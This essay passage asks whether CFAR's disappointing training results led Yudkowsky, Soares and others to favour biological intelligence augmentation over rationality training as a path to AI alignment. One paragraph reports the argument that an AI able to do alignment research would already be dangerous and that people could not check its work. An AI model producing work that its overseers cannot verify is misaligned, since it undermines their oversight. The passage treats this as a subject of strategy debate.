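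Yudkowsky's own standard was that augmented people should stop expecting things to work that sometimes don't. To be reasonably sure that somebody was wrong less than 1 percent of the time, researchers would need to see about 300 confident predictions in a row come true, because a person who is wrong 1 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of getting that many right. Researchers could collect that many by predicting the results of small experiments, but they would then have to assume that somebody reliable about small experiments would also be reliable about a superintelligence. Training faces the same problem of far transfer.

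Augmentation has one advantage over training, because researchers developing it would get better feedback than CFAR had. If it raised intelligence, an ordinary test could detect the change. Researchers could also see whether augmented people solved old problems in mathematics, though neither measure would show whether those people were wiser.

### Whether there is another way

Some critics reject the premise that alignment allows few retries. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Quintin Pope argued that the remaining problems are largely "ordinary engineering challenges" and that methods that work on today's systems should not suddenly fail on more capable ones. If Pope is right, researchers can learn from their mistakes as engineers normally do and don't need to be almost infallible.

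*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes AI as a different source of better researchers. If developers could build trustworthy AI systems about as capable as people, they could run the equivalent of 10,000 excellent researchers at ten times human speed, which would provide 100,000 researcher-years of work every year. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous, and that people who cannot judge proposals could not check its work.

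One commenter thought Yudkowsky had reinvented this plan in a worse form, with augmented humans in place of AI. Both plans hand the problem to a future intelligence. Another commenter answered that the two plans face different difficulties. Most humans already have decent motives, so the task is to make them more intelligent, whereas with AI the task is to give decent motives to a system that is already intelligent. This is an advantage for augmentation, though a smaller one when the changes are large. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves want to begin with visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly and put them in a well-designed institution.

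Time may be the biggest practical problem. A reply to *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* (2026) pointed out that a child who benefited from embryo selection today would not start doing research for another 20 to 25 years, while very capable AI might arrive within 15. The post had argued that speeding up augmentation by ten years would still reduce the risk if advanced AI was 40 or 50 years away.

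Yudkowsky and Soares agree that augmentation could not win a race against AI companies. They say the companies would have to stop first, perhaps for decades, and that it is very uncertain whether augmentation would work even then. But a long halt would also give people time to develop and test better training, so the need for a halt is no reason to prefer augmentation unless one already believes that training can improve thinking only a little.

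### What led people to biology

Four people are especially relevant to the claim that disappointment with CFAR encouraged interest in augmentation, because each knew CFAR or its teaching well.

| Person | On augmentation | On training |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | His top priority after preventing superintelligence | Suggested in 2023 that a brain scanner might teach people to rationalise less |
| Soares | The most promising of several ways forward after a halt to AI | Credited CFAR's methods with 5 to 10 percent of MIRI's research output |
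| Benson-Tilsen | "The only way forward for humanity" | Useful, but hard to share and improve |
| Salamon | Did not propose it in her retrospective | Blamed CFAR's incentives and went on to run redesigned workshops |

None of them cites CFAR's disappointing results as a reason to favour biology. Salamon came closest to a general judgement on training when she left out gjm's hypothesis that training can do little about what holds people back. She responded to CFAR's failings by trying to improve the workshops.

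In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen explains that he had always taken for granted that more brainpower was good. He also says he partly defers to Yudkowsky, whom he considers the best thinker on reducing the risk from AI. If other advocates also defer to him, the number of people who favour augmentation is poor evidence of how many reached that view independently, and Yudkowsky's reasons matter more than anyone else's.

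The best evidence for some disappointment with teaching comes from the discussion of Yudkowsky's advice to "back off and augment". A defender pointed out that Yudkowsky had already published more than a million words on how to approach hard problems. Another user asked whether anyone had read them all and now understood how Yudkowsky would tackle alignment. The defender suggested Soares, and thought a few others, including Garrabrant, had made real progress with some of the ideas. But he admitted that fewer people had taken up Yudkowsky's research than he would have predicted ten years earlier. His main explanation was that nobody had a superintelligence to study, though he allowed that Yudkowsky's approach might be flawed.

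This exchange suggests that some people around Yudkowsky had noticed how hard it was to pass on his way of thinking. His remark about groups that still needed his hints fits with that, since it implies that he no longer expected explanation to be enough. However, the exchange is about essays rather than workshops, and Yudkowsky did not say that he had changed his mind because of his readers.

Other evidence counts against the link. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* discusses the CFAR handbook and augmentation together, and it would have been a natural place to call training a failure, but it doesn't. One participant suggested that brain-scanning research might study the handbook's effects. A commenter described CFAR as a source of recruits for MIRI that also tried to improve their skills, but didn't say whether it had succeeded.

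Pessimism about MIRI's own research better explains Yudkowsky's change of mind. In 2011 he expected to work on alignment himself, in 2022 he described it as too difficult, and in 2023 he called for a halt and for smarter people. Each step follows from the one before, and he explained them in terms of how hard the problem was. The two explanations overlap, because CFAR had trained or recruited several of MIRI's researchers. If the people CFAR had helped most could not solve the problem, that was disappointing news about the training as well as the research. But the problem may have been too hard for them however well they reasoned.

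Progress in genetics explains more about why interest spread. The participants in *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* credited a recent post by two LessWrong writers, GeneSmith and kman, with making gene editing in adults a respectable topic. That post appeared in December 2023, nine months after Yudkowsky's public appeal, so it cannot have persuaded him. It gave other people a specific project to discuss rather than the general goal of making people smarter.

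The new advocates then continued to publicize the subject. Benson-Tilsen promoted the Berkeley Genomics Project, and supporters advertised summits on reproductive technology in June 2025 and June 2026. Funding was harder to find, and one participant in the 2023 dialogue complained that MIRI wanted augmentation while the large effective altruist funders, who could afford it, preferred to use early AI systems to help with alignment.

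CFAR's record may still have mattered indirectly. If its workshops had produced researchers who were visibly solving alignment, fewer people would have looked for a biological alternative, but the same is true of any other approach that might have succeeded, including MIRI's mathematics. A statement from someone who once expected training to be enough and changed their mind because of CFAR would be better evidence of a specific link. Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen have all explained why they favour augmentation, and none of them gives that reason.
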